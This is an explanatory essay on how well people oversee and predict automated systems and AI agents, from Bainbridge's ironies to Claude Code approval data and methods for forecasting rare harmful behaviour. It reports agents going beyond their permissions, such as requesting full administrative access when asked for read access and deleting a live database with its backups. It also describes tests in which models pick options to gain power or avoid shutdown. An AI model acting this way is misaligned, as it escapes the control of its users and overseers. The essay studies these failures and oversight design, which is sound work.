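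They can also lose their knowledge of how the plant behaves, which Bainbridge thought people acquire only by using it and seeing the results. She worried that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, and that later generations would never have the same skills. Similarly, an office manager who cleaned her company's customer database by hand for years may know that two people at one address are often father and son, while a successor who has only approved an agent's merges may not know this.

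Situation awareness differs from both because it concerns what is happening now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator back from a week's holiday has lost this awareness but kept the skill, and can recover the awareness by studying the displays. An operator who has only watched the plant, even every minute for two years, may know exactly what it is doing and still control it badly. Simulator practice would help the second operator, but it wouldn't give the first any information about recent events in the plant.

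Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making them write a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer makes decisions faster and with more information than a person can, nobody can check each decision in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, which takes expertise. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) points out that unskilled supervisors wouldn't know what they were looking for.

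### What happens when the automation fails

Bainbridge argued for these effects but didn't measure their size. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of the argument with a navigation task that could be partly or fully automated by an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When the system failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they were passively receiving information instead of working things out for themselves.

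Other experiments had different results. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, awareness tended to rise with the level of automation, and so did the workload people reported. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 such experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended it against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

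Every experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted automation as greater if the machine did more of a function, such as analysing information, or also took over a later one, such as choosing what to do. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome. The correlation is +1 if the outcome always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

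| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, people performed better while it worked and worse after it failed. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The evidence that more automation reduced people's awareness is weaker. Awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and showed no effect in four. The evidence that more automation reduced workload is weaker still.

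Performance after a breakdown fell most when the machine went from analysing information to choosing actions. Across six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. However, the results listed for each experiment show that only two of the six measured this, so the exact figure isn't reliable.

If the boundary is real, the office manager may cross it earlier than she thinks, while the agent is still only giving advice and she makes every change herself. An agent that tells her two records look alike is analysing information, but one that tells her to merge them is choosing an action. The meta-analysis also found no middle level of automation that offered the benefits without any of the risk.

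These correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size. The researchers counted differences that weren't statistically significant as ties, so they may have missed real effects in small experiments. They also combined several measures of awareness, including direct questions, self-ratings, and mistakes such as following bad advice. A fall in awareness could therefore mean that people were worse at predicting what the machine would do next, or only that they had stopped looking at it.

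### Expert operators in a nuclear control room

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the lumberjack effect in expert operators, using a full simulator of a nuclear plant. The automation helped the operators work through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system. With more automation, they were no worse at handling a failure, and their measured awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect is of little use to designers of complex systems.

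Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation guiding the operators fails or is wrong. In the experiment, a plant valve didn't close but the guidance kept working, and better guidance may well help people deal with a broken valve. They also argued that eight crews per condition might be too few to detect a difference, and that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. The operators' own ratings suggested that they did feel more out of touch at higher levels of automation.

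The reply is convincing about what the experiment tested, but it doesn't show that the lumberjack effect occurs in real control rooms. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis included few studies of real operators, and they call the question open. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* also supports the critics. It found that in a complex control task, people reported less workload as automation increased, even during disruptions, and their performance varied least at the highest level of automation.

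The office manager could face either kind of failure. If the address-checking service goes down, a capable agent may cope better than she would. If the agent has misunderstood which customers count as inactive, she has to notice the mistake herself, and the agent's reports may repeat it.

### Surprises from a machine that works as designed

People can also lose track of automation that is working properly. An automation surprise happens when an automated system does something its operators didn't expect, or doesn't do something they did. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) studied this problem in airliners by examining how well pilots understood the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route.

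Many surprises involve modes, settings that change what the system does with the same input. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed while approaching Strasbourg. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's consultancy, list a possible mode error as the explanation. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times as fast as they intended.

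If this is what happened, the autopilot did what its settings required. The crew could have known how each mode worked and still wrongly predicted what the autopilot would do, because they were mistaken about which mode was on.

### Watching the obstacle and still crashing

The clearest evidence that attention isn't enough comes from cars. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed into an obstacle while looking at it.

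*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail about these 76 drivers. The drivers supervised what appeared to be a highly reliable self-driving system, but a safety driver in the back seat was controlling the car. They followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. Then that car swerved out of the lane, revealing either a balloon made to look like a stationary car or a garbage bag. The drivers had about three seconds to steer or brake, and their own car did not slow down or warn them.

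The researchers had told the drivers before the drive to supervise the car and intervene when necessary, and had given objects in the lane as one example of when they would need to act. During the drive, people who looked away too often or for too long got reminders to watch the road. The researchers also required 30 of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but this made no difference to how drivers responded or how often they crashed.

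The drivers' expectations seem to have mattered more. Of those who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act, and all reported high trust in its ability to handle the obstacle. The drivers gave these answers after the event, so the crash or near miss may have influenced what they said. And because all 76 drivers used the automation, the results don't show how many would have crashed while driving themselves. But three seconds was enough for the other 55 to avoid the obstacle, and some of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel.

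The drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but wrongly predicted that the car would avoid it. Loss of skill can't explain the crashes, because thirty minutes is too short for anyone to forget how to drive. Attention earlier in the drive still mattered. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis by Tivesten and colleagues in which 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the 30 minutes before the obstacle appeared.

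An office manager who reads every command can still make the same mistake. She sees that the agent is about to delete the records of customers who haven't ordered since 2019, remembers that some of them have prepaid contracts, and assumes the agent will leave those out. Requiring her to click "approve", like requiring a driver to hold the wheel, shows that she is present but not that she expects to have to act.

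More recent research hasn't settled how driving automation affects attention in general. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that people looked away from the road much more when the car was partly driving itself, but others didn't. This doesn't contradict the test-track results, which concern people who were looking at the road when the obstacle appeared.

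### Experience teaches people only about the limits they meet

The drivers on the test track had been given accurate information, then went half an hour without needing it. Those who crashed may have concluded from that half hour that the car handled everything. Experience can correct a wrong belief about a system's limits only if people reach those limits, which rarely happens with a very reliable system.

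When people do meet a limit, they can react strongly. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla drivers described cars that braked hard for no visible reason. One driver stopped using the automation for about a month after the car slowed from 80 to about 40 miles per hour almost instantly on an interstate in perfect weather. The drivers were recalling events they had chosen to mention, so the interviews don't show how often people react this way. Drivers who turn the system off may also still be unable to predict when it would brake.

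Drivers linked the sudden braking to Tesla's switch from radar to cameras. If they were right, the switch gave the car a new limitation that years of experience with the old sensors wouldn't have prepared them for.

One solution is to give people practice with the system's limits. Bainbridge recommended simulators for this, and in some cases a short period of manual control in every shift. She advised against making the real system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Simulators can't include faults that nobody knows about, so she thought operators should learn general ways of solving problems. Written procedures have no steps for those faults either, and Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem. She also thought that operators of the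 most successful systems might need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job.

### Which findings should apply to AI agents

The machines in these studies mostly followed fixed rules and had a limited number of modes. An AI agent can choose a different method for each task, and its developer may update it every few weeks. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that Bainbridge's irony still applies to agents, and that using them wears down the abilities people need to oversee them. How far the older results apply to agents depends on whether people or the machines caused them.

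Findings about human memory and attention should carry over to AI agents. People forget knowledge they don't use, whether it concerns a chemical plant or a customer database, and they get bored watching any log in which little happens. Agents could be even harder to watch because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, they produce plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than people can review them. Bainbridge proposed that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed people can follow, even if that is less efficient. For the office manager, this would mean slowing down an agent that merges 2,000 records a minute, which would remove part of the reason for using it.

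The expectation mismatch should also carry over to AI agents, because it came from a run of smooth performance and not from anything specific to cars. An agent that has handled 300 routine merges gives its user the same sort of evidence as 30 minutes of uneventful driving. But drivers on the test track had only three seconds to respond, while a manager who approves commands can take as long as she likes. It is unclear whether more time would correct the expectation, since someone who is sure the agent will leave out the prepaid customers has no reason to take longer.

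Loss of manual skill should matter less for most office work. A pilot can't stop the aircraft in mid-air, but the manager can stop the agent and leave the database as it is while she works out what went wrong. Bainbridge made a similar distinction between processes that are easy and cheap to shut down and those that somebody has to stabilise. Stopping the agent won't help, however, with emails it has already sent.

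It is harder to say whether a breakdown would do more or less harm with agents. In the meta-analysis, the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. A faulty agent may keep working and produce results that look fine. For example, it may fill in plausible postcodes for customers whose real ones it can't find. The manager has plenty of time to correct this mistake but may never find out about it. Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants, where automatic controls can compensate for a growing fault and hide it until it is out of control. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

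Findings about modes are the least likely to carry over. Pilots can study a fixed set of modes, and designers can show clearly which one is on. An agent that makes up its method as it goes has no fixed set, and Mitchell and colleagues note that nobody can list all its possible sequences of actions in advance. Unlike the Strasbourg crew, the manager can first run the agent on a copy of the database. She can also ask it what it intends to do, although reading a model's explanations barely improved the predictions of Hong and Roth's participants.

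Running into a system's limits seems to be the only kind of learning that works, and frequent updates make it less useful. If the manager has learned that her agent confuses foreign addresses, an update may fix that but cause it to confuse married couples instead. She could keep a file of records that caused trouble and test each new version on them before using it on the real database. This would show her whether the old problems were gone, but it would catch a new one only if the file happened to include a record that triggered it.

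## What users foresee and miss as they give AI agents more freedom

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets people hand over tasks in stages within one product. Until August 2026, its default settings required users to approve each action. They could also review a plan first, write rules that let certain commands run without asking, or approve everything in advance and watch. Anthropic can link each user's sessions, so it can see how these choices vary with experience.

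According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

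The figures on auto-approval and interruptions cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start, so the figures don't show how much a typical user would change.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", while Anthropic emphasises that they intervene more. Both descriptions fit the figures, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

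### Better anticipation or later reaction

Anthropic gives two explanations for the extra interruptions. One is that experienced users approve fewer actions in advance, so they have to correct the agent while it works. The other is that they have "more honed instincts" for when to step in. Only the second would mean they had become better at predicting the agent.

Suppose one office manager stops her database agent after seeing it merge the records of two different customers. Another stops hers when it opens the foreign addresses, because she expects it to make mistakes there. Both managers interrupted once, but only the second predicted a problem.

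The shift to auto-approval could in principle explain the whole rise, even if experience made no difference to how often people interrupted within each kind of session. An increase in full auto-approval from 20% to 40% of sessions would raise interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns if people interrupted 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the others. A gap that wide is possible because someone who has to approve each action can refuse it instead of interrupting. But something else probably changed as well. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

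Users' reasons for interrupting don't establish whether they foresaw a mistake or reacted to one. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections. This category combines the two, although a user might supply context before a mistake and a correction after it. In another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic had its language model, Claude, sort the interruptions into these categories.

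Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fall is consistent with the rise among other users, because that rise came from comparing newer users with more experienced ones, while the staff figures compare two dates between which the agent improved. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of foresight, since people may intervene less simply because less goes wrong.

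Three kinds of data would help separate anticipation from reaction:

- The time of each interruption, compared with the time of the first action that the user wanted to undo. Someone who anticipates a mistake stops the agent before that action.
- What the agent would have done without the interruption. Researchers could copy the project as it stood at that moment and let the agent continue several times. If it usually did nothing wrong, the interruption was a false alarm.
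- Turns that the user let run but whose results she later reversed. These are the problems she missed.

If experienced users stopped more mistakes before they happened, without raising more false alarms, that would be good evidence that they had become better at predicting mistakes. If they also raised more false alarms, they might only have become more willing to stop the agent. If most interruptions came after the damage, experience would have taught them to react to mistakes, which is still useful when they can undo what the agent did.

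### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Watching a run is demanding, but approving every action leads to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, where people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) indicates how little they may notice.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

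Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue is still a natural explanation, but showing that testers became less careful would require giving each of them several dangerous commands.

Even if they had, the testers might not have become worse at recognising danger. That depends on how often they refused harmless commands, which the published results don't include. If they refused 3% of harmless commands early on, as Claude Code users do with requests in ordinary work, and 0.5% after 50 requests, then d′, which measures how well people tell harmful commands from harmless ones, would be about 0.9 at both points. The testers would only have become more willing to approve commands. If the rate had stayed at 3%, d′ would have fallen from 0.9 to about 0.2,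 which would suggest that they had stopped reading or understanding the commands.

The experiment measured whether people recognised a danger in front of them, not whether they could forecast one. A tester who refused the command might not have expected it a minute earlier. The experiment also did not test what happens when people move between handover stages. Testers had the same power to approve or refuse at the sixtieth request as at the first, so the decline happened within a single stage.

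Testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with nothing of their own to lose. A developer who knows that a folder holds the only copy of her company's invoices might react faster to a command that deletes it. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The 13.6% figure could therefore be too low or too high for ordinary work.

Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing these requests with a classifier that automatically reviews each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so adding human review would have raised the total only to 943. A fair comparison would also need the share of harmless commands that the classifier blocked, because one that blocked everything would score 100%.

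### Why users question plans more than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may well be true, because plans arrive less often and describe the work in terms users can compare with what they wanted.

But a plan also contains more to object to than a single step does. If a user objected to 3% of individual steps, each independently, she would object to something in 39% of 16-step plans without reading any step more carefully. She might also reject a plan only because it gave her a better idea. Nobody checked whether the rejected plans were worse than the approved ones, or whether the agent followed the plans that users approved.

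Experienced developers seem to assume that an agent will follow its plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom used agents daily at work. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: setting limits before giving the agent a task, planning the work with it, watching it run, and reviewing the results. Mitchell and colleagues cite this study for the finding that developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

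Relying on the plan to predict the run is a practical shortcut, and it would work well with an agent that reliably kept to its plans. But a manager who spends ten minutes on the plan and then assumes the run will match it may notice less during the run than someone who never saw a plan. Many of the complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected are about agents that departed from an agreed course. Neither study measured how often a plan correctly predicts the run.

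Developers also took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Tests are a fairly good check on whether a program gives the right answers in the cases they cover, but they usually won't show what else the agent did, such as changing an unrelated settings file or sending data to an outside service.

Dhanorkar and her co-authors work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the 17 developers they interviewed. The developers described their own habits, so the interviews show that these shortcuts exist, but not how common they are or how often they fail. The researchers chose heavy users because early adopters can show which practices are emerging and help model good ones. They expected less experienced people to have more trouble.

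In an earlier study, *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 developers using the coding agent Cursor on 33 open problems in projects they had previously contributed to. The developers solved about half. Those who gave the agent one piece of a problem at a time succeeded more often than those who handed over the whole problem at once. Working in pieces meant they had to foresee less of what the agent would do before they could check and correct it. But the developers chose their own approach, so those who worked in pieces may have been more skilled or had easier problems. The agent also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far weaker model than current ones, so handing over a whole problem may work better now.

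### From personal approval to automatic review

Many Claude Code users had stopped approving individual actions well before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

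Some of these rules give the agent much more freedom than they seem to. One common type allows any command that starts the programming language Python. It saves the user from repeatedly approving the same harmless script, but a Python program can delete files, send data or do almost anything else on the computer. To know that the rule is safe, the user would have to foresee every program the agent might write. In the database example, a similar rule would let the agent do "anything done with a spreadsheet" just so the manager could avoid approving each weekly summary.

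On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen another setting. On 22 October it said the same default would reach most Claude apps on those plans the following week. The review lets safe actions go ahead and is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

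Anthropic also compared manual approval with automatic review in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, these rates don't apply to ordinary ones. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Still, the comparison gives reason to doubt that a person who approves every action will prevent the most harmful ones.

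Automatic review changes what a user needs to predict. She no longer judges each command, but she has to know what kinds of action the check will stop. When it blocks one, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job, so she may also have to predict what it will try instead. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control, which the check blocked. A user could easily have failed to foresee that action, because the request was only for read access.

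### Regret after a successful task

People can also fail to foresee an action that they asked for. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an agent that can send messages and change files on the user's computer. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting | Understood beforehand what it would do |
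|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 4.00 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.20 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.75 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.70 |

In the email task, all 20 students objected that the agent had sent the message without asking, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. The task was to write *and send* an email, but the students had apparently expected the agent to pause before sending, which nobody had asked it to do. One student admitted having told the agent to send the email, but still thought it should have stopped for a person to review the message.

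Pochampally and colleagues see this as the clearest case of delegation regret, and suggest that it arises because the action can't be undone and other people will see it. The file check had higher stakes, but the student could look at the answer before submitting anything. The tasks also differed in other ways, and the email had the lowest success rating, so some of the discomfort may have come from the email itself. A follow-up study could have the agent send the same message to a professor or to the student's own inbox, with and without a way to recall it.

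The schedule task provides rare evidence of users failing to predict an agent's action. Eight of the 20 students wrote that they were surprised when the agent saved a file they hadn't asked for. Yet on average, students rated how well they had understood beforehand what the agent would do at 3.75 out of 5. Ratings like this can therefore look fairly good even when many people missed something. The students also gave their ratings after seeing the result, when it is easy to believe they had expected it. The researchers could have measured prediction by asking students before each task which files the agent would change and whether it would send anything.

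### Two days of growing comfort

In *DoubleAgents*, a study of seminar scheduling with simulated speakers, participants' average comfort with handing over planning rose from about 5 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale. Their comfort with letting the agent both write and send emails stayed much lower, rising from about 3 to 4.3. Their reported reliance on the system rose from 4.90 to 5.75.

Participants became more willing to let the agent send first invitations, which mostly follow a template, but not emails asking a speaker to clarify something, because those depend on working out what is unclear and how to ask about it. Participants seem to have noticed that these emails are harder to predict, which is a good reason to keep control of them.

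People's comfort seems to depend partly on how predictable a task is, but nobody tested whether it matched how accurately they predicted the system's behavior. One participant planned to spend less time reading individual replies on the second day because the dashboard had matched them on the first. Another skimmed more because the system flagged cases that its rules didn't cover. In a separate test on 100 scenarios, the best version of this flagging feature was right 93% of the time. A participant who assumed it would catch every unusual case would occasionally be wrong, and would be less likely to notice once she had started skimming.

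The agent showed participants its plan for approval before acting, so they could have written down what they expected it to propose before seeing it. If their predictions became more accurate as they grew more comfortable, the extra delegation would seem justified.

Two organisers later used the system for real events, but kept the right to approve every action. They had practised in the simulation for at least two hours with personas based on the people they planned to invite. Real invitations still brought situations that the practice hadn't covered, and one organiser had to go back to the simulation to adjust the agent's rules.

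### What goes wrong at low and high autonomy

User studies rarely include serious failures. For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for them in two public databases of AI incidents. They found 695 cases in which an interaction between people and an AI system went wrong. In 453 of these, a person was involved in each action the system took, which the researchers call low autonomy. In the other 242, the system took the lead and people only delegated, approved or observed.

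The researchers identified 12 kinds of failure, and all of them occurred at both levels. The table shows six, with the share of incidents at each level that involved each kind, calculated from the counts. An incident can involve more than one kind of failure.

| What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The system went beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
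| Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the system | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| The user couldn't tell what it was doing, had done or would do next | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| The problem was visible, but too late to stop | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |

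Actions that users didn't think they had delegated made up the same share at both levels of autonomy. The levels differed most in how often people had time to respond. In one high-autonomy case, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds. In another, a journalist asked an agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The journalist had wrongly predicted what the agent would do, but the mistake mattered only because the agent could pay. A chatbot that misunderstood him the same way would have given him an unwanted recommendation.

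Wang and colleagues warn that the counts reflect what people reported rather than how often each failure happens, and they draw no conclusions from the differences in size. Undetected errors may appear less often at high autonomy because a deleted database is more newsworthy than one an agent left slightly wrong. The two groups also contain different products, since many of the low-autonomy cases involve chatbots, including companion chatbots, rather than agents that use tools. Part of the gap in the last row follows from the definitions, because a person involved at every step will usually have a chance to intervene.

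The incidents are still useful as examples of what people fail to foresee. They can't show whether the same users predict worse when they give the same agent more freedom, because the databases don't record what users expected or the runs where nothing went wrong.

### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They expect people to get worse at supervising agents over time, because of both approval fatigue and the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

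Mitchell and colleagues also suggest, without showing that it has happened, that tired users could make agents harder to oversee. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve any plan that reads well, training may reward agents for producing confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve. A careful user would then have less information for predicting what an agent will do. Users approve 97% of requests in Claude Code, and at that rate an approval is weak evidence that the action was a good one.

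Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons why people may not learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines. The first is that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while a person using an agent has to authorise actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds. The second is that agents change too fast for people to catch up. The first reason explains why adapting is harder, but not why it would be impossible. The second is stronger, because lessons learned from one version of an agent may not apply to the next.

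Anthropic's February study found that the most experienced users interrupt agents more often than beginners do. We would expect the opposite if overseeing agents simply wore people down. Anthropic concludes that these users haven't necessarily given up oversight and seem to be actively monitoring the agent.

The two views may both be right. People could tire while reviewing 50 requests in an afternoon and still learn, over hundreds of sessions, where an agent tends to go wrong. Fatigue might even be one reason they switch from approving actions to watching. More interruptions also don't rule out a loss of skill. A developer may often stop the agent because it is slow or has misunderstood her, while becoming less able to spot a subtle error in its code.

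The evidence for lasting harm is also indirect. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, developers' reports of boredom, and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures whether people oversee an agent better or worse after six months than in the first week.

One of their proposals could provide that measurement: planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. An employer could plant similar errors in a copy of a project, where they can do no harm, and test the same developers in their first week and again after six months. Asking the developers each time what they expected the agent to do next would show whether their foresight had changed along with their vigilance.

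## Predicting rare and unfamiliar behaviour

A developer who has overseen an agent for six months may never have seen the most harmful thing it does. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 1,000, someone who always predicts that it won't is right 99.9% of the time and gets an almost perfect Brier score.

Watching more runs helps less than people might expect. If an agent does something harmful in one in 1,000 runs, there is a 74% chance that someone who watches 300 runs will never see it. Over a million runs, the agent would do it about 1,000 times.

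### What a clean record rules out

Suppose each run has the same chance r of going wrong, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three is −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996, rounded up. After 300 runs with no harmful behaviour, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful runs is 1%, so a deployment of one million runs could still include 10,000 harmful ones.

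| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate | Harmful runs this allows in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations.

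The upper bound isn't an estimate of the rate, which could be zero. A common way to estimate a rate from very few events is to add half an event to the count and one run to the total. After 300 clean runs, this gives 0.5 ÷ 301, or about 1,700 harmful runs in a million. But that number comes entirely from the half event the method adds, so we learn little about the agent from it.

An office manager who runs her database agent once a night would need 30,000 nights without a failure, or 82 years, to bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000. A vendor that runs the same agent once a night for each of 200 companies would need only 150 such nights.

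The runs also have to be comparable to the ones being forecast. Three hundred nights of merging duplicates don't count towards a forecast of how the agent will write emails, and the manager may have to restart the count after the agent is updated. She must also notice the harm. If she would catch only half of the harmful runs, her upper bound doubles to 6/n.

### Estimating risk from near misses

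A run that ends well may still have come close to going badly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near misses to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of queries from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can send the same query many times and count, or calculate the model's probability of giving one particular answer.
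3. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
4. For each of the ten, work out the share S of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which researchers convert back into a probability.

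The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, these values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that produces a straight line.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces the behaviour once in 1,000 attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 produces it once in 100. If p is the riskiest query's probability of producing the behaviour, this tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by two thirds. If this pattern continues, the riskiest query in 100,000 should produce the behaviour about 13% of the time, although someone who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably not have seen it.

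The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

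A second test is closer to how agents behave. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option would give it more power, keep it from being switched off or copy it elsewhere. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 5 percentage points on average. Forecasts matter most when no instructions in the small sample had made the model favour the harmful option, and in those cases the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

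These experiments extended the line to at most 1,000 times the number of queries in the sample. Jones and colleagues expect it to hold for billions of queries, but checking that would have been too expensive. They assumed that queries after deployment would resemble those in the sample, which may be wrong if attackers adapt or users find new uses for the model.

A vendor could apply the same idea to the database agent by running 300 past jobs 100 times each on copies of the data. If one of those jobs leads the agent to overwrite the backups once in 100 attempts, a single run of each job would probably miss the overwrite, while 100 runs of each would probably reveal which job causes it.

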